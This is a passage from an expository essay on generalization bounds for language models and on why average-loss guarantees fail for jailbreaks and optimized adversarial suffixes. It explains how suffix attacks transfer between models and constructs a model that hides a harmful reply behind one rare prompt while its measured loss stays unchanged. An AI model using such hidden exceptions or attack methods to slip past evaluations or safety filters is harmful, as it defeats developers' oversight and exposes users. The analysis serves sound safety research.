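# Generalization Bounds for Language Models and Adversarially Chosen Prompts

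## What a generalization bound for a language model promises

A generalization bound is a theorem that puts an upper limit on a trained model's average error on new data. One can compute the limit from the model's average error on its training data, the amount of that data, and a measure of the model's complexity. Statisticians have proved such bounds for decades, but for large neural networks they were usually too weak to rule out any level of error. Researchers first proved informative bounds for large language models only a few years ago, and now have them for models with 70 billion parameters and for the smaller models that companies use as safety filters.

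These theorems assume that new data comes from the same source as the training data, but a language model open to the public gets prompts from anyone. Some people type a jailbreak, which is a prompt built to make a model give a reply that its developers trained it to refuse. Others append an adversarial suffix, which is a string, found by an optimization program, that makes the model comply with the request before it. How much a bound on average error still guarantees once users send such prompts depends on what the bound averages over.

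### Probabilities, log loss and KL divergence

A language model works on tokens, the words and pieces of words in a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt (the text so far, which learning theory calls the context), the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

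The model therefore puts a number on every possible reply, including the ones its developers hope never to see.

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the text that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits. The loss is one bit for a token that the model assigned a probability of one half, and about ten bits for a token at one in a thousand. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 15.6 bits per token. Some papers use natural logarithms and measure loss in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits.

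No predictor gets the loss down to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose that after some prompt "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and a model gives them probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4. It pays 0.415 bits half the time and 2 bits the other half, or 1.21 bits on average. A perfect predictor would pay 1 bit. The difference, 0.21 bits, is the KL divergence of the model from the truth: the extra log loss that one pays, on average, for predicting with one distribution when the data come from another. For a true distribution P and a model Q the formula is

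KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log [ P(y) / Q(y) ],

with the sum running over all replies y. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, split the expected loss in just this way, into the entropy of the data, which even a perfect predictor pays, and the KL divergence.

Let D be the training distribution, from which we assume the training prompts and texts come. The excess log loss ε is the KL divergence averaged over prompts from D. Nobody knows the entropy of natural text exactly, so the theorems below bound the total log loss, which includes both ε and the entropy. Since entropy is never negative, the same bound applies to ε.

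### The compression bound

Low training loss alone is weak evidence that a model will do well on new text. Training selects the model for its fit to the sample, and a model with billions of parameters can memorize much of that sample. The compression bound corrects for this by adding a penalty that grows with the length of the model's description. There are few short descriptions, so it is very unlikely that any of them would fit a large sample well by luck.

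Qiu and colleagues restate the standard form. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every model h satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ · √[ ( L(h) · ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ) / 2n ].

- R(h) is the model's average loss on new examples from D, the quantity one would like to know.
- R̂(h) is its average loss on the training sample.
- Δ is the width of the range in which the loss on a single example can fall. For a loss that counts errors as 1 and correct answers as 0, Δ is 1.
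- L(h) is the number of bits in a description from which someone could rebuild the model, using a coding scheme that was settled before anyone looked at the sample.
- n is the number of examples. They must be i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), which means that each comes separately from the one distribution D.
- δ is the chance of an unlucky sample, so unrepresentative that the inequality fails. Authors usually set it to 0.05 or 0.01.

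Learning theorists call this a PAC guarantee, for "probably approximately correct".

The proof uses the sampling conditions when it applies Hoeffding's inequality to a single model chosen before looking at the data. Because the n examples are independent, the model's losses on them are independent numbers in a range of width Δ, so their average falls below the true mean by more than t with probability at most exp(−2nt²/Δ²). Training, however, chooses the model using the data, so the inequality has to hold for all candidates together. The proof therefore gives each model its own share of the permitted failure probability, δ · 2^(−L(h)), so models with longer descriptions get smaller shares. If no description is the beginning of another, the shares add up to at most δ by Kraft's inequality. Setting exp(−2nt²/Δ²) equal to the model's share and solving for t gives the square-root term.

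PAC-Bayes bounds generalize the idea from a single model to a probability distribution over models. They replace the L(h) · ln 2 term with the KL divergence between that distribution and a "prior" fixed in advance. For a single model and a prior that favours short descriptions, the KL divergence reduces to description length.

The formula doesn't apply directly to log loss, because a model can give the next token a probability arbitrarily close to zero, so the loss has no upper limit and Δ would be infinite. The usual remedy is prediction smoothing, which mixes the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution given a small weight α. Each of the V tokens in the vocabulary then has a probability of at least α/V, so the loss on any token is at most log₂(V/α) bits. With 50,000 tokens and α = 0.1, the maximum is about 19 bits.

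A true bound is still useless, or vacuous, if its right-hand side is no lower than the loss of uniform guessing, or if it only limits an error rate to at most 100%. For years, nearly every bound on a large network was vacuous because L(h) grew with the number of parameters.

### Bounds for real models

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) computed the first bounds for pretrained large language models that beat random guessing. They counted each document as one example, because documents can be sampled independently while the tokens within a document depend on one another. This keeps n small, and modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so L(h) had to shrink drastically. They trained GPT-2-type models using SubLoRA, in which a short vector, passed through fixed random matrices, determines every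 change to the weights. They then rounded and compressed that vector.

For the version with 124 million parameters, the bound was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. That bound is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 4,500 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The same calculation for an ordinarily trained GPT-2 gave a vacuous bound of 70.76 bits. But compression raised the model's loss on held-out text to 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for the ordinary model, and the compressed model often wrote ungrammatical sentences, so nobody would deploy it. Its guarantee did cover new prompts, because the average is over new documents from D, which contain new prompts.

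A second paper, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024), gave up some of that coverage for much tighter bounds. It counted every token as an example. Tokens are not independent, but given the text so far, the gap between the expected and actual loss at each position has a mean of zero. Sequences with that property are called martingale differences, and Azuma's inequality applies to them as Hoeffding's does to independent draws. Because n was now in the trillions, the model's description could be far larger without making the bound too loose. Rounding the weights after training made the description small enough, without changing the training.

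The team computed bounds for Meta's LLaMA2 models, rounded to 2 bits per weight, using Amber, a text collection of 1.2 trillion tokens. The bounds were 4.28 bits per token for the model with 7 billion parameters, 4.51 for 13 billion and 6.39 for 70 billion, compared with 14.97 for random guessing. These models write good text. The guarantee loosens as they grow because a model with ten times the parameters, at 2 bits each, has ten times the description length and so a penalty about three times as large.

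What the token-level theorem averages over is easy to miss. Its left-hand side is

(1/m) · Σ E[ −log₂ p_h(Xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ],

where m is the number of tokens, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁ is the training text before position i, exactly as it stood, and the expectation redraws only the next token Xᵢ. Every prompt in this sum is already in the training text. Lotfi and colleagues are open about this: the bound ensures generalization at prompts seen in training, "but not on data with contexts that are different." They argue that the quantity is informative all the same. What follows a given stretch of text is usually quite open, so a model that had only memorized the actual continuations would do badly when someone redrew them. An estimate of the bounded quantity also tracked the results of GPT-2 models on other benchmarks, with a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy. That is decent evidence that the quantity measures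 something real, though it comes from a few sizes of one model family. It does not extend the theorem. Someone who types a sentence that is not in the training text, even a perfectly innocent one, has left the set of prompts over which the average runs.

Later work on pretraining has tightened the bounds while keeping this average. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's loss on new data into three parts: the irreducible error (the entropy of text), the approximation gap (how far the training loss sits above that entropy) and the generalization gap (how much worse the model does on new data than in training). The first two add up to the training loss, so only the generalization gap needs a theorem. The paper's inequality accounts for the variance of the loss, so its main penalty shrinks in proportion to description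 length per token, whereas the older bound used the square root of that small number.

For a typical case they assume a vocabulary of 50,000, weights rounded to 3 bits and 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a given computing budget. The certified gap is then about 1.8 nats per token. For comparison, the training loss is about 2 nats, and a bound becomes vacuous at 11. They evaluated the bound on the Pythia models, a family whose training data and intermediate versions are public, and found that it improved with model size. One limitation they list is that the bounds "constrain only the token-wise generalization gap". They add that loss on natural text may matter less than the quality of what a model generates.

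Qiu and colleagues use a shorter description in the same inequality. A "student" model trains on text that it generates itself, while a "teacher" trained on real data selects which samples the student learns from, so that the selected text is distributed like the teacher's own. The list of selections is enough to rebuild the student. Recording each selection takes a number of bits roughly equal to the KL divergence between teacher and student at that point, which is almost zero when the two nearly agree. The length of the list does not depend directly on the number of parameters. For models trained at the 20-to-1 ratio, it is around 1 bit per parameter, and this figure falls as models grow. The resulting bounds are the tightest so far for models with a billion parameters. They are tighter even than the bounds from an idealized method that rounds weights to 4 bits without any loss of accuracy.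 However, they apply to the student, so a developer who wants a certificate for an existing model gets one for a distilled copy of it.

For models that are trained further with rewards, the bound again averages over new prompts. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied training in which a model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and correct answers earn a reward. Each training problem is one i.i.d. draw, and the bound concerns expected accuracy on new problems from the same distribution. They encode only the change that this training makes to an existing model with 4 billion parameters, using very few numbers. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11% of the measured accuracy. The guarantees "apply only when the deployment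 distribution matches the training distribution". If they have a labelled sample from another distribution, they can certify the model there too, and the bound then needs no penalty for the model's description because the model was chosen without reference to that sample.

### Certificates for safety judges

All the pretraining bounds concern the prediction of ordinary text, and a model can predict text very well and still comply with a harmful request. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bears more directly on harmful requests. It certifies judges, which are models that read a prompt together with a reply and label the pair safe or unsafe. The loss is 1 when the judge disagrees with the reference label and 0 when it agrees, so R(h) is the judge's error rate. The pairs come from a fixed distribution of prompts and a fixed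 generator that writes the replies.

The judges begin as existing guardrail models, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Their original weights cost nothing in the bound, provided that they do not depend on the certification sample. Only the adaptation to the new safety data counts towards L(h), and Lamb and colleagues make it extraordinarily small. In one configuration the trained numbers take 64 bits, but the scale factors needed to read them, one for each layer of the network, take another 512. Sharing a single scale factor across all layers brings the total from 576 bits down to 80. In the square-root formula above, with 792 examples and δ at 0.05, that lowers the penalty from about 0.50 to about 0.19. (The certificates themselves use a slightly sharper inequality.)

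Across five judges and four public benchmarks, the results for error rate were as follows.

| Benchmark | Examples | Measured error on test data | Certified error, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida (jailbreak attempts) | 792 | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation (prompts only) | 1,344 | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

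On BeaverTails the certificate is barely above the measured error. On the jailbreak set it is about twice the measured error, because that set has only 792 examples. A vacuous certificate doesn't mean that a judge is bad. Standard fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, gave somewhat more accurate judges, with 14.0 to 14.6% error on BeaverTails, but their certificates were all vacuous, at 100%, because their descriptions were 0.8 million to 28 million bits long.

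The Egida row shows that a certificate can cover attacks. Lamb and colleagues write that the i.i.d. condition "places no restriction on the content of the distribution", which may include adversarial prompts, jailbreak attempts and long conversations. However, the distribution must stay the same after certification. A new system prompt, a new generator, different sampling settings or a different mix of prompts each require a new certificate. The replies in Egida come from ten open-weight models, and the certificate covers that mixture but not any single model in it.

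If jailbreaks keep arriving in the same proportions as in Egida and target the same ten models, the judge mislabels at most 36 to 39.5% of the pairs. The bound no longer applies when someone invents a new family of jailbreaks. Recomputing it takes only one pass over a labelled sample of the new attacks, but that sample can't be collected until the attacks exist.

### Every model, but only the average prompt

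The theorems differ in their loss functions and in how they measure complexity, but they share one logical form. Write S for the sample of n examples from D. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S:

for every model h: [ average over x from D of loss(h, x) ] ≤ [ average over S of loss(h, x) ] + penalty(h).

The phrase "for every model" comes after the draw of the sample S, so the developer can look at S, search through billions of candidates by any method, and keep the best one, and the inequality still holds for it. Lamb and colleagues use that freedom when they train and certify a judge on the same data. The penalty includes the model's description length to account for this freedom.

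For prompts there is no "for every". There is only an average over D. Someone who faces an attacker would want a statement of another form:

for every model h and every prompt x: loss(h, x) is small.

The average loss can be small even when the loss at some rare prompt is as large as its range allows, so a small average does not guarantee a small loss on a prompt an attacker chooses. The attacker chooses the prompt after the data is sampled and the model is trained, and the penalty in the bound does not account for that choice.

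Testing on held-out data does not remove the difficulty, because it still bounds only the average over D. If the model was finished before anyone used the test set, L(h) drops out of the formula and the penalty becomes Δ · √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ). With 10,000 test prompts and δ at 0.05, this gives a tight bound, with the true error rate at most about 1.2 percentage points above the measured one.

Two assumptions connect that average to what happens in use. The same-distribution assumption is that future prompts come from D. The blind-draw assumption is that whoever supplies the prompts does so without looking at the trained model. Textbooks combine both in the phrase "i.i.d. test data", but an attacker can break them in different ways. A person who pastes in a jailbreak from an old public list has never examined the model, yet such prompts may be far more common in that person's traffic than under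 D. Another person may draw ordinary prompts from D, try each on the model, and keep the one that fails. The guarantee no longer holds for that prompt, even though every candidate came from D, because the selected prompt follows a new distribution that depends on the trained model. No sample collected before training could have represented that distribution.

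## How little an average log loss says about a single prompt

An average over D restricts what a model can do on individual prompts because KL divergence is never negative, so good behaviour on one prompt cannot cancel bad behaviour on another. A model with a small ε must therefore do well on any prompt that makes up a large share of D. The restriction weakens in proportion to a prompt's rarity.

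### Dividing by the probability of the prompt

Suppose that someone knows ε, measured in nats and for whole replies. By definition

ε = Σ D(x) · KL(x),

where the sum runs over all prompts, D(x) is the probability of prompt x, and KL(x) is short for the KL divergence of the model's replies to x from the true ones. No term is negative, so no single term can exceed the total. Hence D(x) · KL(x) ≤ ε, or

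KL(x) ≤ ε / D(x).

The same step works for a class of prompts with total probability m. The terms that belong to the class add up to at most ε, and dividing their sum by m gives the average within the class:

average of KL(x) over the class ≤ ε / m.

This is the simplest case of a change-of-measure inequality, which converts a bound under one distribution into a bound under another. A more general form appears later.

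A limit on KL divergence becomes a limit on harm if the true distribution never produces a harmful reply. Let q be the probability that the model gives a harmful reply to x. All the true probability lies on harmless replies, and the model has only 1 − q left to spread over them. It loses least by spreading this in the true proportions, so that each harmless reply gets (1 − q) times its true probability. Every reply that actually occurs then costs an extra ln(1/(1 − q)) nats, and any other way of spreading costs more on average. So KL(x) ≥ ln(1/(1 − q)), which rearranges to q ≤ 1 − exp(−KL(x)). The right-hand side rises ever more slowly as KL(x) grows, so by Jensen's inequality its average over a class is no larger than its value at the average KL divergence:

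average harm probability over the class ≤ 1 − exp(−ε / m).

With ε = 0.01 nats the limits are as follows.

| Share of D that the class makes up (m) | ε / m, in nats | Harm probability on the class, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 99.995% |

The limit exceeds 50% when the class makes up less than about 1.4% of D. If a service answers a billion prompts a day and a class makes up 0.1% of them, the service gets a million prompts a day from that class, and the bound permits almost any result on those prompts.

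An ε of 0.01 is also optimistic. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the KL divergence of a whole reply generally grows with its length, and proves that the growth is proportional to length for one simple family of models. For a reply of 100 tokens, a total of 0.01 nats is 0.0001 nats per token. At 0.01 nats per token, ε would be 1 nat, and the limit would be 63% for the average over all of D, even without singling out a rare class.

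The direction of the KL divergence makes this worse. Log loss rises sharply when a model gives too little probability to text that does occur, but probability placed on text that never occurs raises the loss only by leaving less for the rest. If harmful replies never occurred in the data, a model that gave one 1% of the time on every prompt would increase its loss by about 0.01 nats per reply.

Dividing by m works for any nonnegative loss, including the error rates of the safety judges described above. The best certificate for a judge on BeaverTails allowed an error rate of 16.9%, so that judge could mislabel every pair in a class that makes up 16% of the data and still satisfy the certificate. Even if a finished model fails on none of 10,000 prompts drawn from D, its failure rate is only known to be at most 0.03% with 95% confidence, and it may still fail on every prompt in a class rarer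 than that.

### A suffix of twenty tokens

An adversarial suffix is far rarer than any class in the table. The tokenizer of OLMo 2 1B, an open model used in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025), has 100,278 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens. If D spread its probability evenly over them, each would have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. With ε = 0.01, the KL divergence at a prompt of that probability may be as large as 10⁹⁸ nats. The limit on harm is then 1 − exp(−10⁹⁸), which is so close to 1 that it is vacuous. To bring it down to 50%, a developer would need an ε below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

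Real text is not spread evenly, so the true probability of a particular string of gibberish could be many orders of magnitude higher or lower than an even spread would imply. It would have to be about 98 orders of magnitude higher for the bound to be meaningful.

The single-prompt bound is also weak for ordinary sentences. At roughly 2 nats per token, the training loss in the last section's typical case, a 20-token sentence has a probability of about e⁻⁴⁰, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, and the bound on KL divergence at that sentence is over 10¹⁵ nats. Almost nothing people type is common enough, word for word, for this bound to be useful. The bound for classes protects ordinary users. An innocent question about cooking belongs to a large class of similar questions on which the model must do well on average. The bound allows exceptions within the class, but someone who picks a question without regard to the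 model's weaknesses is unlikely to hit one, whereas an attacker looks for them.

### The limit is exact

No better proof could improve this bound, because some models reach it. Suppose a class of prompts makes up 0.1% of D, and a model matches the true distribution exactly on every other prompt. On the class, the model gives each harmless reply e⁻¹⁰ times its true probability and puts the remaining probability on one harmful reply. The KL divergence is 10 nats on the class and zero elsewhere, so ε is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. The harm probability on the class is 99.995%, as in the table.

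The same construction with a single rare prompt barely changes the average log loss. Suppose that a prompt ending in the 20-token suffix has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and that the model answers it harmfully with a probability of 1 − 10⁻⁹. The KL divergence on that prompt is about 21 nats, which adds about 2 × 10⁻⁹⁹ nats to ε. The chance that this prompt appears among ten trillion prompts drawn from D is 10⁻⁸⁷. The doctored model and the original therefore have identical training and test losses.

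The only other part of the compression bound that the change could affect is the length of the model's description. The suffix adds 332 bits (20 tokens at 16.6 bits each), and a harmful reply of 200 tokens adds about 3,300 more. The instruction to give the reply after the suffix is short if the coding scheme allows lists of exceptions. A model with 7 billion parameters at 2 bits each already takes 14 billion bits, so the change increases the penalty in the bound by less than one part in a million.

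Could another method get a guarantee for every class from the same data? Statisticians have answered a closely related question about prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain an unknown outcome with, say, 95% probability. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges may be right for 95% of patients overall and yet wrong for every patient under 25. One way to protect all groups is to divide, as above. If the ranges miss only 0.5% of patients overall, they miss at most 5% in any group that makes up a tenth of the population, but they have to be very wide to miss so rarely.

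Barber and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the distribution, any method that protects every group of a given size needs ranges essentially as wide, on average, as those from the crude division. If the guarantee must hold at each individual point and the patients' characteristics vary continuously, the ranges must have infinite expected width. These theorems concern intervals, not language models, so they are only an analogy here. Barber and colleagues also show that a method can protect every group with ranges of reasonable width if the groups are simple enough and fixed in advance. A developer can do something similar by listing kinds of prompts and testing each separately. About 300 samples without a failure certify a failure rate of at most 1% for one kind, however rare it is under D. But the developer has to think of that kind and obtain prompts from it before the attacker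 does.

### Models with equal loss and different behaviour

The doctored model above is a thought experiment, but Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the same point in *Position* by training real networks. They argue that test loss is no longer informative about the properties people care about most in language models, because models with the same test loss can differ in those properties. In statistics, a property is non-identifiable if no amount of data could determine it.

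Their experiment used an artificial language with two rules. Every sequence has as many a's as b's, and no a comes after a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so no sequence in the language starts that way. Its probability under D is therefore zero, the true distribution of replies to it is undefined, and the model's reply to it doesn't affect log loss. The model could still follow the first rule by continuing the prompt so that the numbers of a's and b's match. Reizinger and colleagues call this rule extrapolation.

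They trained a small transformer on the language and tested it on eight-letter prompts that break the second rule. They then trained two more versions with an additional loss on impossible prompts, which had unequal numbers of a's and b's for one version and equal numbers for the other.

| Training | Loss on held-out sequences | Impossible prompts completed with equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| The language only | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
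| Plus impossible prompts with unequal numbers | 0.0223 | 0% |
| Plus impossible prompts with equal numbers | 0.0199 | 83% |

The version that extrapolates best also has the lowest loss. But the losses of the first two differ by less than the variation between training runs, so nobody could have told from the loss that one follows the rule almost half the time and the other never does. An untrained network never follows the rule, so the network that follows it in 43.7% of cases learned to do so without being rewarded for it. Reizinger and colleagues attribute this to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and a training method to arrive at some solutions and not others. The language is a toy and the model is tiny, and *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024), a follow-up, notes that it was unclear whether the behaviour was peculiar to the transformer or to that language.

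Prompts with exactly zero probability are an extreme case, since most language models assign every string some probability and one may assume the same of D. Reizinger and colleagues therefore use a looser definition, in which a property of a distribution p is ε-non-identifiable if some distribution q lacks the property even though KL(p ‖ q) ≤ ε. They prove that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from worked examples in its prompt, can be ε-non-identifiable.

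The proof applies the rare-prompt construction in a more natural setting. It starts from a type of artificial text for which earlier researchers had proved that a perfect predictor learns in context. It changes the text's distribution only after prompts made up of n worked examples and a question, moving just enough probability from the best answer to the runner-up to reverse their order. The total probability of such prompts is at most cⁿ for some constant c below 1, because each additional example requires another separator in the right place. The KL divergence, in nats, is at most a constant times cⁿ. If c were one half, twenty examples would bring cⁿ below one millionth. Longer prompts of this kind are rarer, so a model can be wrong about them with a smaller increase in its average log loss.

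*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) derives failures from the transformer architecture itself, without assuming that anyone set out to spoil the model. The task is to copy a string of bits, and the measure is log-perplexity, the average log loss per token. The theorem covers transformers with commonly used position encodings. If such a model correctly and confidently copies some string at every length, then for every sufficiently large length there is another string that it copies wrongly, with a log-perplexity almost as low.

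The reason is a kind of continuity in which changing one bit of a long enough prompt hardly changes the model's output probabilities. When asked to copy a thousand bits that differ in one place from a string it copies confidently, the model reproduces the familiar string and gets that bit wrong. If it gave the correct bit a probability of one in a million, the log loss on that bit is 13.8 nats, but the average over the thousand bits rises by only 0.014. Veličković and colleagues saw this pattern in a small transformer they trained to copy, and more noisily in Google's Gemma 3 4B, by comparing a string of zeros with one that ends in a single 1. The average in this example is over the tokens of one reply, whereas ε also averages over prompts, which can hide a rare failure further. The failure here is a copying error rather than a harmful reply.

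### The excess loss is unknown

The calculations so far assumed that ε is known, but a developer can measure only the sum of ε and the entropy of the text, which is unknown. Chen and colleagues note that KL divergence from the data distribution cannot be estimated in general, because it depends on the true probability of each reply. An exception is distillation, where the data come from a second model whose probabilities are available.

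Scheibner and colleagues measured how predictable English text becomes as a model sees more of the preceding text. A model's log loss is an upper limit on the entropy, so if the loss levelled off, that would hint at where the entropy lies. For web text, the loss was still falling after about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. Three of the four models gave almost identical results at long range. The result is compatible with an old conjecture that the entropy per character eventually falls to zero. If that conjecture is true, nearly all of the remaining loss deep into a long text would be excess over the entropy.

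Another approach is to fit a curve to the losses of larger and larger models and read off the floor that the curve approaches. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) did this with 77 public model checkpoints on recent web text. It used a floor of 0.317 nats per byte and repeated the fits for floors between 0.260 and 0.334. At about 4.8 characters per token, that range is about 0.35 nats per token wide, so the uncertainty about ε for a single token is 35 times the value assumed for an entire reply in the table above.

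Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also measured how much of the excess shows up as disagreement between models. When several models differ, pooling their predictions lowers the loss, and the improvement is a part of ε that one can measure without knowing the entropy. This method cannot detect errors that all the models share, and those errors would matter more than any others if every model had learned the same wrong response to an unusual prompt.

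Better statistics alone will not certify that ε is small. That requires a guaranteed lower limit on the entropy, and *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that such limits are necessarily weak. Without assumptions about the source, a high-confidence lower limit computed from N samples can hardly exceed 2 ln N plus a small constant, because a sample in which no document occurs twice looks much the same whether the source has a vast but finite stock of documents or an endless one. With a billion documents, one could certify at most about 47 nats of entropy per document. A document of a thousand tokens at 2 nats each has a log loss of 2,000 nats, so the data alone could not rule out that more than 1,950 of them are excess.

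Assumptions about the structure of language can improve on this, but the guarantee then depends on those assumptions. In *Know Your Limits*, Badger and Neligeorge (2025) consider it computationally infeasible to estimate entropy accurately with current standard language models, and they propose a different architecture that estimates it token by token.

To get a rigorous bound, a developer can use the certified total log loss in place of ε. For the LLaMA2 model with 7 billion parameters, the certified loss was 4.28 bits per token, or 2.97 nats. With m = 1, the formula then limits the probability that the next token is harmful to 1 − exp(−2.97), or 95%. This bound is for one token, averaged over prompts that were already in the training text.

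### A perfect imitator

The formula for harm also assumed that the true distribution never produces a harmful reply. For a model trained on web text, the true distribution is whatever people wrote on the web. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used a language model to help sort three million pages from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, three large collections used for training. They classed 2.1 to 4.1% of the pages as toxic, meaning that the text promotes harm and does not merely discuss it. These figures are approximate. On a hand-labelled test set, 87% of the pages their classifier flagged were toxic, and it found 79% of the toxic pages.

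A model with ε = 0 on such a corpus has the lowest possible log loss, but it writes toxic pages as often as the corpus contains them. If people usually follow a prompt with something vile, the model does so just as often. With a small positive ε, the rate can be higher. For example, if 3% of the true replies are harmful and ε is 0.01 nats, the model's rate may be as high as 6.1%.

Log loss even penalizes a model for behaving better than its data. If people in the corpus answer certain prompts harmfully half the time, a model that does so only 1% of the time, and otherwise matches the data, has an excess log loss of about 1.6 nats on those prompts, while a model that matches the data exactly has none. Developers who selected models by their loss on this text alone would choose the more harmful one. Su, Kempe and Ullrich start from this gap between low loss and good behavior in their theorem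 on jailbreaks, discussed below.

Before releasing a model, developers train it further on replies that people have written or approved. We can take D to be the distribution of those prompts and replies. If the approved replies contain nothing harmful, the formula applies again, with ε measured against the new distribution. The assumption about harm then holds, but the formula still divides by m, so a low average loss guarantees as little about a prompt that is rare in the safety training as it does about a sentence that is rare in pretraining.

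### Trained networks are not worst cases

A natural objection is that nobody trains a model by taking a perfect predictor and adding a hidden, disastrous failure. Networks respond reasonably to sentences that no one has written before, and people rely on this every day. Lotfi and colleagues observe that neural networks in general are flexible enough to fit their training data and still get the test data either right or wrong, yet in practice training finds settings that get it right. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains this by a soft preference for simple solutions. The network could represent almost anything, but it tends towards the simpler solutions among those that fit the data.

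*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) makes a related objection to the argument that, because so many possible goals are compatible with deception, advanced AIs would probably deceive their developers. The number of bad models that fit the data is likewise a poor guide to how often training produces one.

This reply is fairly strong against the doctored model. A harmful exception for one arbitrary string of tokens makes a model slightly more complicated without improving its fit to the training data, so nothing in training favours it. The reply is weaker for prompts that resemble some of the training data in one respect and other data in another. For example, a dangerous request in an unusual format may share its format with prompts the model was trained to answer and its content with prompts it was trained to refuse. Answering and refusing may both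 be simple ways to extend the training data, and a preference for simplicity does not always favour refusing. In the artificial language, both rules were extremely simple, and the ordinary networks followed the surviving one in between 34% and 63% of cases, depending on the training run. The version that never followed it was also trained by ordinary gradient methods, with some additional data.

The reply does not rescue the bound either. The original model and the doctored one have the same training loss and nearly the same description length, so every premise of the theorem holds for both, and the theorem cannot distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires either a further premise, such as a theory of what training tends to find, or tests on the unusual prompts themselves. Both approaches are legitimate, and tests may be strong evidence about a given model. But tests support predictions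 only about the prompts someone tried and others like them, and confidence in those predictions comes from the tests rather than from the bound. Reizinger and colleagues had to run the completions to find the 43.7%, because a loss of 0.0215 was equally compatible with zero.

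## How attackers choose prompts, and which assumption each way breaks

A bound on average loss applies to users' prompts only if the prompts come from D (the same-distribution assumption) and nobody chose them by studying the trained model (the blind-draw assumption). An attacker can break either assumption or both, and a defense that restores one may leave the other broken.

| How the attacker gets the prompt | Probability of the prompt under D | Does the choice depend on the trained model? |
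|---|---|---|
| Copies a known jailbreak | Often low | No |
| Optimizes a suffix | Negligible | Yes |
| Rephrases a request in ordinary language | Close to that of the original request | Only when the attacker keeps what works |
| Tries many random variations | Depends on the variations | Only when the attacker keeps what works |
| Adapts each prompt to earlier replies | Anything | Yes, at every step |

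Copied jailbreaks are the least serious problem for the theory and the only kind of attack with a remedy this simple. They come from a different distribution, but the developer can sample from it too. A labelled sample of known jailbreaks gives a valid new certificate, as the Egida benchmark did for safety judges.

### Optimized suffixes

Andy Zou and colleagues published the best-known search for adversarial suffixes in 2023. It produces strings of 20 tokens. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) gives its budget as 513,000 model evaluations across two open models. The resulting suffix is the best of a huge number of candidates, all scored on a trained model, so the blind-draw assumption fails. The same-distribution assumption also fails, because almost any such string has negligible probability under D.

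An attacker does not need access to the target model. In tests by Jain and colleagues, suffixes optimized on Vicuna and Guanaco succeeded in 79% of cases against Vicuna and 96% against Guanaco. The same suffixes succeeded in 70% of cases against Falcon, but only 12% against MPT and 4% against ChatGLM, none of which were used in the optimization. Models trained on similar data can share weaknesses, so a prompt chosen by studying one of them is not chosen independently of the others.

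Researchers measure how unusual a prompt is by its perplexity, the exponential of its average log loss per token:

perplexity(x) = exp[ −(1/t) · Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ],

where t is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 1,000 corresponds to choosing evenly among 1,000 tokens at every step. The ordinary GPT-2 in the first section, with a loss of 4.35 bits per token, had a perplexity of about 20 on held-out text. Since nobody knows the probabilities under D, those of some language model have to stand in for them, and the numbers depend on which model one uses. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) objects that such perplexities are not comparable across models.

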